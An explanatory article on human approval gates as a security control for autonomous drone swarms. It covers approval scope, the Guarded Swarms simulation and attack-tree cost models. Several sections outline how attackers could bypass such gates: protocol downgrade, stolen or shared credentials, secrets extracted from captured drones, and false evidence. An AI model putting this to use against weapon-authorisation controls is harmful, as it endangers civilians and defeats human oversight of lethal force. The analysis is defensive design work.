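# Human authorisation as a security control on autonomous swarms

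## Swarms and the points at which a person can be asked to approve

A swarm is a group of three or more uncrewed units (drones, ground robots, driverless vehicles) that coordinate with one another and that people supervise as a group. Rescue services are interested in swarms because many small aircraft can search a disaster area faster than one. Armed forces want them for reconnaissance, supply, and attacks that overwhelm a defence with numbers. A swarm does most things without anyone's permission, but many designs require a person's approval for a few functions, especially striking a target. That approval is called authorisation, or sign-off, and the person who grants or refuses it is the approver. People usually defend the requirement on moral or legal grounds, but it may also serve as a security measure by making the swarm harder to attack or misuse. Whether it does depends a good deal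 on the type of swarm and on when in the mission the person is asked to approve.

The minimum of three units for a swarm is a convention. *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026) adopts it for work at the German Aerospace Center. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that some experts accept two units while others start at forty. Coordination matters more than the number of units. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded each one separately, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that such shows are true swarms. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) suggests the word "proto-swarm" for attacks that use many systems with no internal coordination.

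### Three things sold under one name

Manufacturers, ministries and journalists use "swarm" more loosely, for many pilots flying one drone each, for one operator directing many units, and for units that divide the work among themselves. The point at which a person can be asked to approve is different in each case.

Operation Spider's Web is the best-known drone attack flown by many pilots. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SSU, attacked four Russian air bases with small explosive drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia inside wooden cabins on trucks. The SSU reports in *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence* that it delivered 150 drones and destroyed 41 aircraft. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of drones that took off at 117. Operators outside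 Russia flew them over Russian mobile phone networks, and open-source autopilot software held each drone steady while commands lagged. President Zelensky spoke of "a corresponding number of drone operators" in a statement carried by MyInd's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web destroys over 40 Russian warplanes*. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) therefore treats the raid as a feat of coordination, not machine autonomy.

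Even here the pilots did not choose the targets. RBC-Ukraine reported that they received specific targets and minimal other information, so the choice lay with someone above them. It is less clear how much control people had in the final seconds. Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation* describes drones that lost their signal, switched to pre-programmed flight paths and AI algorithms, and set off their warheads automatically on reaching the target. CSIS thinks AI probably helped with targeting but found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes. If the Euromaidan Press description is right, the last human decision about any drone that lost contact came before the link failed, even if the drone had a pilot.

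Giving each drone its own pilot takes many people, and militaries are funding systems in which one operator directs many units. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, argues that most of today's "swarms" are systems of this kind and should be called "single operator, multi-platform" instead. The operator sets a task and software flies the aircraft. In January 2026 the Pentagon's innovation unit and its partners opened a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns a commander's instructions, given by voice, text or touch, into machine commands for a whole fleet (DIU, 2026). Ukrainian troops already control groups of drones for front-line supply, and doubled the cargo they delivered within a month, according to *Ціла група дронів одночасно* ("A whole group of drones at once"), a November 2026 report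 by the outlet Texty.org.ua.

Units that divide the work among themselves go a step further. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a live exercise between US military academies, with up to 25 drones a side, in which software matched drones to targets under one of two rules. Under the first, each drone went for the nearest enemy. Under the second, which did better, an algorithm assigned the enemies so that no two drones from the same side chased the same one. The American company Shield AI announced in June 2026 that its Hivemind software had reassigned targets between different types of drone in mid-flight without human input. This is the company's own account, relayed in InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026).

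There is little combat experience with swarms. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ukrainian units had used coordination software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time. RUSI judges that nobody has yet used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. These accounts can both be true, because a hundred small flights is a small number for that war.

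Some systems combine these arrangements. Shield AI has a contract to put its Hivemind autonomy software on LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000. The drones are to manoeuvre together without human intervention while a single operator controls any decision to strike, according to Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* (2026). It is unclear from that description whether one decision covers one drone, one target or every drone in the air.

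### One mission, from launch to recall

A critical function is one whose misuse does serious harm. In weapons, these are usually selecting targets and engaging them. Verbruggen describes a design method in which engineers assign each step of the targeting process to a human or a machine. Suppose a military unit sends twenty armed drones to destroy five vehicles in a valley.

Launch is not a critical function as long as someone must still approve the strike, because the drones can return without attacking. For a one-way drone that already has a target in its memory and needs no later approval, launch is the most critical step, because the launch order is also the order to strike.

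Navigation covers routes, spacing and collision avoidance. Software has to handle it because nobody can steer twenty aircraft around each other by hand. Navigation rarely counts as critical for small drones, but it can for a driverless lorry, which could kill people by turning into a crowd even with no weapon on board.

In detection, sensors pick out objects and software labels them, for example as "vehicle, probably armoured". A label harms nobody by itself, so detection falls outside the list too. But detection supplies most of what the approver will later see, which makes it a good target for interference.

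Target selection is critical. It involves two decisions that vendors tend to conflate, which vehicles to attack and which drone to send to each. Once a person has made the first decision, the second is mostly routine. Engagement, meaning the dive or the release of a munition, is critical in every case and usually irreversible.

Recall ends the mission early. If someone misuses it, the owner normally loses only the mission, and requiring sign-off would be counterproductive because it would slow an abort after a mistake. A swarm guarding a convoy is an exception, since recalling it leaves the convoy exposed. Operators also cannot count on recall to undo a bad approval. Verbruggen cites researchers who think some swarms might be hard to abort once they behave dangerously, and any swarm needs time to settle into a new state after a command.

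### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system performs a function only after someone approves it. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless someone stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without supervision. These terms describe individual functions better than whole machines. The twenty drones could navigate without supervision, detect vehicles under an operator who can correct the labels, and still need approval before they dive.

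Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe how a group of aircraft in CODE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, sent proposed actions to a human supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data.

"On the loop" covers a much wider range of oversight, which Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich divide by timing. An operator may watch constantly and intervene in real time, review the system occasionally and change only what it does later, or set limits before it starts deciding anything. The last form is close to pre-authorisation, which is approval given in advance for a class of targets, an area or a period rather than for a single act. A swarm working within such limits can strike while nobody is watching, and under this scheme a human still counts as on the loop.

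If the person doesn't respond, a strike that needs approval is blocked, while one that needs only the absence of a veto goes ahead. An attacker who cuts the radio link therefore prevents strikes in the first design but prevents vetoes in the second.

### What one approval covers

A person can approve each unit's action, each target, a whole mission, or an area in which the swarm may act. This choice determines how many decisions the person must make and how much damage one wrong decision can cause. The table gives illustrative numbers for the valley mission, with four drones per vehicle, and for the same mission at ten times the size.

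| One approval covers | Approvals for 20 drones, 5 targets | Approvals for 200 drones, 50 targets | What one false approval releases in the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 20 | 200 | One drone |
| One target | 5 | 50 | Four drones against one target |
| One mission | 1 | 1 | All 200 drones against all 50 listed targets |
| One area | 1 | 1 | Attacks on anything inside the boundary that fits the target description, while the approval lasts |

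The choice of approval point hardly matters with five drones, but with 200 it determines what kind of weakness the system has. Approval per unit limits the damage from any single error or forgery, but one person must then answer 200 requests within the drones' flight time. Approval per mission requires only one answer, but a single error or forgery can compromise the whole mission. *GURU* (2026) notes that DARPA's OFFSET programme planned for as many as 250 air and ground robots, so a swarm of 200 is plausible.

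Approving each unit separately has a further problem in swarms that reassign tasks. If the approver clears drone 7 to hit a particular vehicle and drone 7 crashes, drone 12 takes over but needs a new approval. An approval tied to the vehicle would still apply to drone 12.

Engineers and planners have been moving towards broader approvals for some time. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that controlling individual units in a swarm is both impossible and counterproductive, and that control must shift to the swarm as a whole. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 tiny drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to ask for "a box" of airspace instead. This change concerned air traffic rather than weapons, but it was also a shift from approving individual units to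 approving an area.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich seem to disagree with part of this. They write that keeping a human in the loop is virtually impossible when no central node directs the swarm, and they favour central control for high-stakes missions. But Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give an example of a decentralised swarm in which a human picks the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm works out which unit attacks. Much of the conflict disappears once the level of approval is clear. Nobody can approve each move of a self-organising swarm, but a person can still approve the target, provided no unit can attack without that approval. Central control also has a weakness, which the Lieber Institute article describes. If someone compromises or misleads the lead unit, every follower inherits the error. The article also stresses that designers fix the place of the human decision before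 the swarm flies, so a commander can't add one afterwards.

### Approval as protection, and approval as a duty

Most writing on human control concerns what people owe one another when machines use force or allocate limited rescue resources. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does, from design through to later review, and that having a human in the loop is not enough. Longo worries that organisations will reduce this demand to logs and formal authorisations that show control only on paper, while the operator nearest the machine takes the blame. States' rules on human control differ.

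Sign-off works as a security control only if requiring a person's approval makes it harder for an adversary to get what they want. This test is separate from Longo's, and sign-off can pass one while failing the other. A bored approver who understands little of what is on the screen fails Longo's standard but may still stop an outsider who cannot produce a valid approval. Even a careful and fully accountable approver gives no protection if the drones will also obey commands that bypass the approver.

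*Guarded Swarms*, an architecture for mixed groups of air and ground vehicles, uses both justifications for human authorisation. Its design paper, *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (2026), presents explicit authorisation as consistent with arguments for meaningful human control. The simulated version that followed, *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), uses authorisation as a security control. The system forms a mission only with human authorisation and refuses to form one from conflicting, stale or unauthorised evidence. A script supplied the approvals in that test, so the result applies to how the system filters evidence and does not show how a real approver would behave.

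### What an adversary may want

An adversary may want the swarm to strike the wrong vehicle, its own side or a crowd. The adversary could take over the controls, forge an approval, or leave every control intact and corrupt the information that the swarm and its approver rely on. The Lieber Institute article describes a slow form of this last method, in which an enemy distorts a swarm's shared picture of its surroundings over weeks while the swarm's internal records stay consistent.

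Another adversary only wants to stop the swarm from working. It can do this by jamming the swarm's radio links (blocking them with interference) or by disabling the unit that leads the others. Requiring human approval can help this attacker, who can then stop the swarm by preventing the approval from reaching it. If a defender relies on the swarm to intercept incoming missiles, the swarm fails at that task even when it waits safely for permission.

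The remaining goal is insider misuse, in which an operator, commander or maintenance technician with legitimate access uses the swarm for a purpose that the organisation never approved. This person does not need to forge anything and may know exactly what a normal request looks like. A technician still has to get the request past the approver. When the insider is the approver, requiring a single sign-off does not help, and any protection has to come from a second person or from limits that the approver cannot lift.

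## How an authorisation gate works

An authorisation gate is the part of a system that blocks a function until it receives a valid approval. Companies that sell swarm software publish little about how their gates work. Guarded Swarms is easier to examine because Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, at universities in Munich, Rome and Molise, published its rules and then implemented them in a simulation.

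The simulated swarm guards a stretch of coast 400 metres square. It has two four-rotor drones, which hover at 12 and 20 metres, and one ground vehicle near the shoreline. A small drone flies in from the sea at 6 metres per second. If a supervisor approves, one of the swarm's drones intercepts the intruder and follows it while the ground vehicle observes. Nothing in the simulation fires a weapon, so the gate controls the interception. The vehicles run real autopilot code and move realistically, but the sensor readings are synthetic.

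### From sensor readings to a vehicle task

Information moves through the system as tokens, which are messages with a type, a time stamp and a lifetime. The rules form a Petri net, a mathematical model in which a step can happen only when every token it requires is present. A step cannot use a token whose lifetime has run out.

Radar and radio receivers cover a wide area of sea. The only camera is on one of the drones, points in a fixed direction and covers a narrow cone out to 120 metres. Software first interprets each sensor's readings separately, labelling a radar contact "possible UAV" and a radio signal "likely drone link". If the two agree and fall within three seconds of each other, the system creates a candidate target. The candidate becomes a confirmed threat only if the camera shows an aerial object within another three-second window. The system also uses microphones, but it can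 confirm a threat without them.

The supervisor's decision comes in only after this. The system forms a mission when a confirmed threat and an approval for the same target are both valid at the same time. Dispatch software assigns interception to the nearest drone and observation to the ground vehicle, and software on each vehicle turns its task into movements.

| Token | What the system needs to create it | Lifetime |
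|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | A reading from one sensor | 4 seconds |
| Candidate | Matching radar and radio interpretations | 4 seconds |
| Confirmed threat | A candidate and a camera confirmation | 10 seconds |
| Authorisation | The supervisor's approval of that target | 15 seconds |
| Mission | A valid threat and a valid authorisation for the same target | 10 seconds |

Each vehicle task carries a record of its origins, so an investigator can trace it back to the original sensor readings and to the supervisor who approved it.

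The earlier design paper, *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, explains why approval is a token like the others and not a separate conversation between the operator and the machine. This design turns rules of engagement and resource limits into conditions that the software checks at a known point. If a supervisor refuses or never answers, the approval token is missing and no mission forms. Engineers call this failing closed, whereas a system that fails open would go ahead without approval. A designer who wanted two people to agree could require two approval tokens.

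The steps before the gate also determine which decisions reach a person. When the intruder came from far to the east or from behind, radar and radio produced a candidate in all 20 runs for each direction, but the drone never crossed the camera's view. No threat was confirmed, so the supervisor had nothing to approve. Requiring camera confirmation limits false alarms and spares the supervisor from judging weak evidence, but in those 40 runs the position of one camera determined the outcome without any human decision.

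### Why an approval names one target and expires

Naming the target and setting an expiry time makes an approval much less useful to anyone who steals or misdirects it. An approval that named no target could release an attack on whatever the software was tracking when it arrived. One that never expired could take effect long after the situation had changed, and an adversary who recorded it might be able to send it again. The same limits protect against accidents, such as an approval that arrives late over a poor radio link.

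The timing rule is simple enough to write down. Suppose that the system confirms a threat at time *c* and the supervisor approves it at time *a*, both in seconds. The threat is valid from *c* to *c* + 10 and the approval from *a* to *a* + 15. A mission can form only if those two periods overlap, which requires that

*a* ≤ *c* + 10 and *c* ≤ *a* + 15.

An approval can arrive up to ten seconds after the latest confirmation, but a new confirmation can arrive up to fifteen seconds after the approval and still lead to a mission. If a target disappears behind a building after the supervisor approves and reappears twelve seconds later, the swarm may act on a picture the supervisor has never seen. This probably makes no difference if the target is a drone over open water, but a vehicle might have moved into a crowd in the meantime.

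The expiry times depend on accurate time stamps. An interpretation in this system keeps the time stamp of the original sensor reading, so delayed camera evidence is not treated as new. However, the software stamps candidates and confirmed threats with the time it creates them. A threat based on two-second-old camera evidence therefore stays valid for a full ten seconds after its creation. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* describes the correction as simple but postpones it because it would have changed every measurement in the study.

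Every run had a single intruder, so the experiments did not test whether an approval for one target could release a mission against another. The software does compare the target named in the approval with the one named in the threat. With several objects in view, that comparison would also depend on the tracking software distinguishing them correctly. If it swapped the labels of two vehicles that passed close to each other, an approval for one would then apply to the other.

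### Refused and late approvals

To test a refusal, the researchers let evidence build up normally and had the supervisor deny permission. The system kept reconfirming the same intruder, producing an average of 43 confirmed-threat tokens per run, but it formed no mission in any of the 20 runs. It also formed none in 20 runs with conflicting evidence or in 20 runs in which camera confirmation came too late, but those runs stopped at earlier steps. The system formed a mission in all 60 comparable runs in which the supervisor approved.

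Twenty runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 16 per cent. This uncertainty matters less here than it would for a human or a machine-learning system, because the gate follows fixed rules. The researchers treat the runs as checks that the code meets its specification, which seems right.

Since the supervisor was a program with a preset answer and delay, these runs test the gate and not human judgment. Even a correct gate does not help against an attacker who can write a mission straight onto the swarm's internal network. This is one reason the design also gives each vehicle an independent veto, a separate component that can block an unsafe command even if the main software is compromised.

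The researchers then varied how long the supervisor took to approve after the first confirmed threat. The last column of the table follows from the intruder's constant speed.

| Delay before approval | Runs that produced a mission | Average time from first observation to mission | Distance the intruder flew during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 20 of 20 | 12.2 seconds | 0 metres |
| 5 seconds | 20 of 20 | 17.2 seconds | 30 metres |
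| 10 seconds | 20 of 20 | 22.2 seconds | 60 metres |
| 20 seconds | 0 of 20 | No mission | 120 metres |

The software was very fast. Almost all of the 12.2 seconds in the first row passed while the intruder flew from microphone range into radar range and then camera range. After that, each second of hesitation added a second to the total, until the approval came too late to have an effect.

The cut-off depends on how long the camera could see the intruder. The intruder crossed the camera's view in about 8.5 seconds, and the system kept renewing the threat during that time. The last confirmation stayed valid for another ten seconds, so the threat expired about 18.5 seconds after it first appeared. When an approval came at 20 seconds, there was no valid threat, and no new one appeared in the fifteen seconds before the approval expired.

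### Time to think against fresh evidence

In this scenario the supervisor had at most 18.5 seconds to notice the request, study the evidence, decide and get the answer back to the swarm. A designer can allow more time by giving threats a longer lifetime, but then the swarm may act on older evidence. If a supervisor needed a full minute, the camera's last view of the intruder would be 51.5 seconds old. At 6 metres per second, the intruder would have flown about 310 metres since then, more than three quarters of the way across the simulated coast. A threat lifetime of three seconds would keep the evidence fresher but leave the supervisor only 11.5 seconds.

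The most awkward part of this trade-off is that an approval can succeed on old evidence, and the experiment tested no delay at which this would happen. After ten seconds, the camera's last confirmation was only about a second and a half old, so every successful approval rested on recent evidence. Under the timing rule, an approval at 18 seconds would also have worked, even though the camera would have lost the intruder 9.5 seconds earlier, when it was 57 metres from its position at approval.

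A mission also has its own ten-second lifetime. When confirmations stopped in the simulation, the interceptor held the target's last known position until the mission expired, then returned. This failure is safe for a drone that only follows its target, but a munition that dived on the last known position might hit whatever was there instead.

*Guarded Swarms in the Loop* recommends setting the threat's lifetime according to how long a decision is likely to take, as well as how often the sensors report. This is sensible, but the researchers cannot use a scripted supervisor to measure how long a person takes to decide. They plan to build a console for real operators, which would let them measure decision times and workload.

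Better sensing would ease the conflict. A camera that could turn to follow the intruder would keep renewing the evidence of the threat, so the supervisor could take longer to decide. The right lifetime also depends on the kind of target. A parked armoured vehicle will probably be in the same place a minute later, which is a reason to set a longer lifetime for it than for a flying drone. But civilians can walk up to the vehicle within that minute, and a lifetime based only on its position would not account for them.

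### One approval and two interceptors

In an early version of the simulation, two of the swarm's own drones collided even though nobody had attacked the system and the approval was valid. The collision happened because, by design, the first mission did not use up the approval. While the approval remained valid, the gate issued a new mission against the same target each time the system reconfirmed the threat.

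The dispatch software should have ignored the repeats, but it recognised them by mission number, and each new mission had a new number. It therefore treated each one as a new order and looked again for the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, the two drones alternated as the nearest, and both were ordered to intercept it. One descended from 20 metres and the other climbed from 12, and they met at the interception height of 15 metres.

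The independent veto was running on both drones but did not prevent the crash. Each drone measured its distance from obstacles with a single forward-pointing laser beam, and the two approached each other from above, below and the side. After the impact, the veto detected that a drone had tilted too far, but it could only order the drone to hold its position, which does not help a drone that has flipped over.

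The researchers fixed the fault by making the dispatch software recognise repeats by target instead of by mission number. It now assigns each target once, and the drone that receives the task keeps it. More generally, when an approval stays valid for a period, every later step has to be idempotent, meaning that it produces the same result whether the order arrives once or forty times. The original design did not mention this requirement, and the team discovered it only by running the system.

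An approval that expired on first use would also have kept the second drone away. But the supervisor would have had to approve again whenever a mission lapsed before the interception was complete, which adds requests when time is short.

The gate worked as designed, but the swarm still did something nobody had intended, because the approval specified a target and a time limit but not the number of drones. In an armed swarm, the same fault could send many munitions at a target when the approver expected only one. An approval that also stated a maximum number of drones would limit the damage, provided software outside the dispatcher enforced it.

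### Approving an area instead of a target

Approval for each target already exists on real hardware. *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) describes a trial with a 14-metre boat and a remotely operated gun. A human operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the engagement, after which the system controlled the gun and hit the target from about a kilometre away. The trial used a single boat, not a swarm. The operator decided both that the target was a threat and that the system should engage it, whereas in the Guarded Swarms simulation, software decided that an object was a threat and the supervisor decided only whether to act.

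Norway's army has received drones with which an operator can approve a search of a whole area and then decide about each target separately. Bjerknes, whose team updates the software, gives an example in *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, an article from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI. He imagines an operator sending a swarm to find every enemy target in a large area and then deciding what to do about the results.

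A Swedish test in January went further, using software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems on ALMA, an attack drone from BAE Systems. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September that the drone had relied on a map drawn by people. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) ("Without human intervention") gives more detail from the same report. The drone detected several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by but never intervened.

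If the map marked out where the drone could attack, people pre-authorised the strike by approving an area and a set of criteria before take-off. Software would then have chosen the target, and no one would have had to approve that choice before the strike.

Accounts of the test differ on how isolated the drone was. *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) has "zero external comms" in its headline, while InternetUA reports a continuous connection. Most likely, the drone did not need the link to find and strike its target, but the test team kept one so that the standby pilot could take over. If so, the test had a human on the loop only while the connection held.

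Scaleout's own article, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), explains how the company's software chooses a target. It may describe a different flight at the same Swedish test site, because it names a different airframe, the Airolit S1, and lists missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles as the targets. The software scores each detected object against criteria that people can set for the mission, updates the ranking continuously, and passes the highest-scoring object to the navigation software. If a more valuable target appears during the flight, the drone can switch to it without human approval. Under the rules of Guarded Swarms, the same switch would need a new approval.

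The two systems also treat stale evidence differently. When the Guarded Swarms camera lost sight of the intruder, the threat expired within ten seconds and a late approval could not revive it. In Scaleout's system, the drone's software, not the gate, determines whether old evidence still justifies an attack. When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and keeps searching. The software stores the time of the last detection and its confidence in it, which it can use to decide whether to continue. If it finds the target again with enough confidence, the drone resumes its approach.

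An area approval also has to last much longer than the fifteen seconds allowed in Guarded Swarms. Scaleout gives a range of 5 kilometres and a speed of about 20 metres per second, so flying that distance would take a little over four minutes. In that time, one vehicle can leave the area and another can enter it, and the original approval would cover the second vehicle if it fitted the criteria.

If a person gives permission before take-off, an adversary has no approval message to block or forge during the flight. The adversary can instead try to change the map or the scoring criteria before launch, or to make the wrong object score highly. A person who checked each target might notice either kind of interference.

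Area approval is older than the current generation of AI. InternetUA points out that Harpy, an Israeli munition in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. But Harpy detects radar emissions, and civilian vehicles rarely emit anything that resembles an air-defence radar's signal. The Swedish drone relied on a camera and a small image-recognition model, and had to tell one kind of vehicle from another in snow. The more kinds of object that could be mistaken for a target, the more an area approval depends on the software identifying them correctly.

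Scaleout's design allows for a gate. Its modules can run separately, so a drone can search and report without starting an attack, and the company presents this as a way to adjust the level of autonomy to the rules of engagement. An armed force could require approval after the software ranks its targets and before the drone approaches one. Approval for each target would then be a setting, and how well it protected against misuse would depend on who could change that setting before takeoff.

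## When a required approval raises the cost of attack, and when it lowers it

If someone can switch off an approval gate before take-off, an attacker has no reason to forge an approval. Attackers generally take the route that requires the least money, skill, time and risk, so the strength of the gate matters less than how hard it is to bypass. Security engineers draw attack trees to compare the possible routes.

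### Attack trees

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explains the method with a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top of the tree. Below it are four ways to reach the goal: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR node, which costs as much as its cheapest branch. To overhear the combination, an attacker must both listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud. Steps that must all succeed meet at an AND node, and their costs add up.

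The tree also helps to test countermeasures. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, the bribe might rise to $80,000. The attacker would then hire thugs for $60,000 instead, so opening the safe would cost only $40,000 more than before.

An authorisation gate is an AND node. In Guarded Swarms, a mission needs both a confirmed threat and an approval, so an attacker who uses the normal route has to supply both. But the gate makes misuse harder only if every route to the function passes through it. If one route is unguarded, the attacker can bypass the gate with less effort. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) describes a plausible example, in which an attacker makes a drone or its ground station fall back on an older,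 less secure radio protocol that the owner left enabled.

### A worked example with invented costs

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter. An adversary wants an armed swarm to strike the wrong target. If no human approval is required, forging a command costs 10 units, and feeding the swarm false evidence so that its own software picks the wrong target costs 6. Both methods always work, so the minimum cost of attack is 6.

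The designer then adds a gate. To forge a command, the attacker must now also steal the approver's credential, a digital key that proves an approval is genuine. This costs 15 and brings the total to 25. An attacker who uses false evidence must now convince the approver as well as the software, and each try succeeds with probability *q*. If each try costs 6, the tries are independent and nobody punishes a failure, the attacker needs 1/*q* tries on average, at an expected cost of 6/*q*.

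| Route | No gate | Enforced gate, *q* = 0.5 | Enforced gate, *q* = 0.9 | Gate with a bypass, *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged command | 10 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| False evidence | 6 | 12 | 6.7 | 12 |
| Cheapest route | 6 | 12 | 6.7 | 10 |

An approver who catches half of the false requests doubles the cost of misuse, while one who catches a tenth of them raises it by only about a tenth. Making the credential harder to steal adds nothing in either case, because false evidence already costs the attacker less than stealing it. Schneier similarly argues that doubling the key length of PGP, an email encryption program, is pointless when an attacker can record what the user types.

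It makes more sense to help the approver catch more false requests, but only until another attack costs less than false evidence. Once *q* falls below 0.24, false evidence costs more than 25 and the attacker will steal the credential instead. If the gate has a bypass, the limit comes sooner, at *q* = 0.6, when false evidence costs as much as a forged command that skips the gate. Improving the approver's judgment further doesn't raise the cost of attack until someone closes the bypass. A bypass is a realistic worry, since in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* the dispatch software accepted forged missions that had skipped the authorisation step.

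### Repeated tries and the risk of exposure

The example's weakest assumption is probably that attempts are independent, since an approver who has refused one strange request may look harder at the next. A proof in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) gives an attacker two attempts at each control, with the second less likely to succeed. Suppose that false evidence convinces the approver half the time on the first try and a quarter of the time on the second. An attacker who gives up after two tries succeeds 62.5 per cent of the time and spends 9 units on average, or 14.4 per success instead of 12. The probabilities in the proof served a mathematical purpose, so they are no guide to how real approvers behave.

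The attacker's odds can also improve if each refusal reveals what the approver finds suspicious or if the approver gets tired. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) considers an extreme case in which a defence always stops the first attempt and never the second. False evidence would then cost exactly 12.

A refusal may also expose the attacker. Suppose that each refusal does so with probability *d*, and that exposure ends the attack. If the approver refuses and nobody investigates, the attacker is back at the start and can try again. The chance *P* of eventual success therefore satisfies

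*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*P*, which gives *P* = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*).

When *q* and *d* are both 0.5, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability 0.67. If the approver accepts only one false request in ten, this falls to 0.18. But if *d* is zero, the attacker always succeeds eventually, however careful the approver is. An organisation that dismisses refused requests as sensor glitches therefore loses much of the protection the gate could provide.

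Exposure alone doesn't change the average cost of a success. With *q* and *d* at 0.5, the attacker spends 8 units on average and succeeds two times in three, so each success still costs 12 units on average. The cost rises only if exposure brings the attacker some further harm, such as losing an agent or a secret technique, or going to prison. If that harm is equivalent to 20 units, the average cost per success rises to 22.

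Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, build such losses into the tree. They calculate an attacker's expected profit as

Outcome = −Costs + *p*(Gains − π) − (1 − *p*)π₋,

where *p* is the chance of success, and π and π₋ are the average penalties after a success and after a failure. In their example, an attack costs $14,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of gaining $150,000. The average penalty is $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure. The expected result is a loss of $100, so a rational thief would not attack. Without the penalties, the same attack would make $1,000 on average.

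The method assumes that attackers want a profit, and the researchers concede that it fits terrorism badly. It also fits wartime enemies badly, since a foreign army risks little from a refused request except revealing its technique. A maintenance technician who sends a false request, however, could go to prison. Requiring approval may therefore deter insiders much better than it deters enemy soldiers, unless the insider is the approver.

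Exposure is harder to rely on when there are many attackers. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, imagines 100,000 of them facing 15 defences in a row. Each attempt on a defence has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it and the same chance of exposing the attacker. Lohn calculates a less than 5 per cent chance that anyone gets through. However, this calculation uses the average number of attempts for every attacker. In practice, some attackers get lucky early and break through before anyone notices them. Applying the formula for *P* to each defence accounts for this luck and puts the chance of at least one breach at about 99 per cent. A gate that would stop an average attacker may therefore not stop the luckiest of a large number. Bringing the chance of a breach back below 5 per cent would take 22 defences. Lohn's main conclusion still holds,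 because seven more defences are a small addition for stopping so many attackers.

Lohn also mentions that human approval can slow an attack, which gives defenders time to discover it. This delay helps in an office network, where an intrusion can last for weeks, but it helps less when a swarm is already in the air.

### When one theft pays for two steps

Adding up the costs of the steps under an AND node assumes that the attacker pays for each step separately. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) shows what happens when one step serves two purposes. An intruder wants to enter an office through a turnstile and then a locked door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. A forged badge costs $100 and works at either barrier. If each barrier needed its own badge, the cheapest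 attack would be to distract the guard and follow the employee, for $110. If one badge can be used at both, the cheapest attack costs $100.

The difference is small for the office but could be large for a swarm. In the worked example, the gate adds 15 to the cost of a forged command because the attacker has to steal a second credential. If the key for sending commands and the key for approving strikes are on the same laptop, one theft may yield both, which would remove most of that 15.

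*Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) lists extraction from captured drones, infiltration of the supply chain, help from insiders and insecure wireless set-up as ways for attackers to get credentials. For an attacker who already has a key, sending it over the radio link is cheaper and less risky than building a rogue drone to join the group. The paper deals with credentials for network access, but captured drones also matter for approvals. If every drone stores the secret that creates approvals, the enemy could extract it from any drone that crashes in its territory and approve strikes by all the others. If each drone can only check approvals, the enemy has to get at the approver's equipment instead.

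### How the size of the group changes the cost

Whether a larger swarm costs more to misuse depends on what one approval covers. The table uses the invented costs of 10 for a forged command and 15 for a stolen credential, and assumes the attacker wants to control every drone.

| Arrangement | 1 drone | 20 drones | 200 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone needs its own approval, with a separate credential | 25 | 500 | 5,000 |
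| Each drone needs its own approval, but one credential works for all | 25 | 215 | 2,015 |
| One approval covers the whole fleet | 25 | 25 | 25 |

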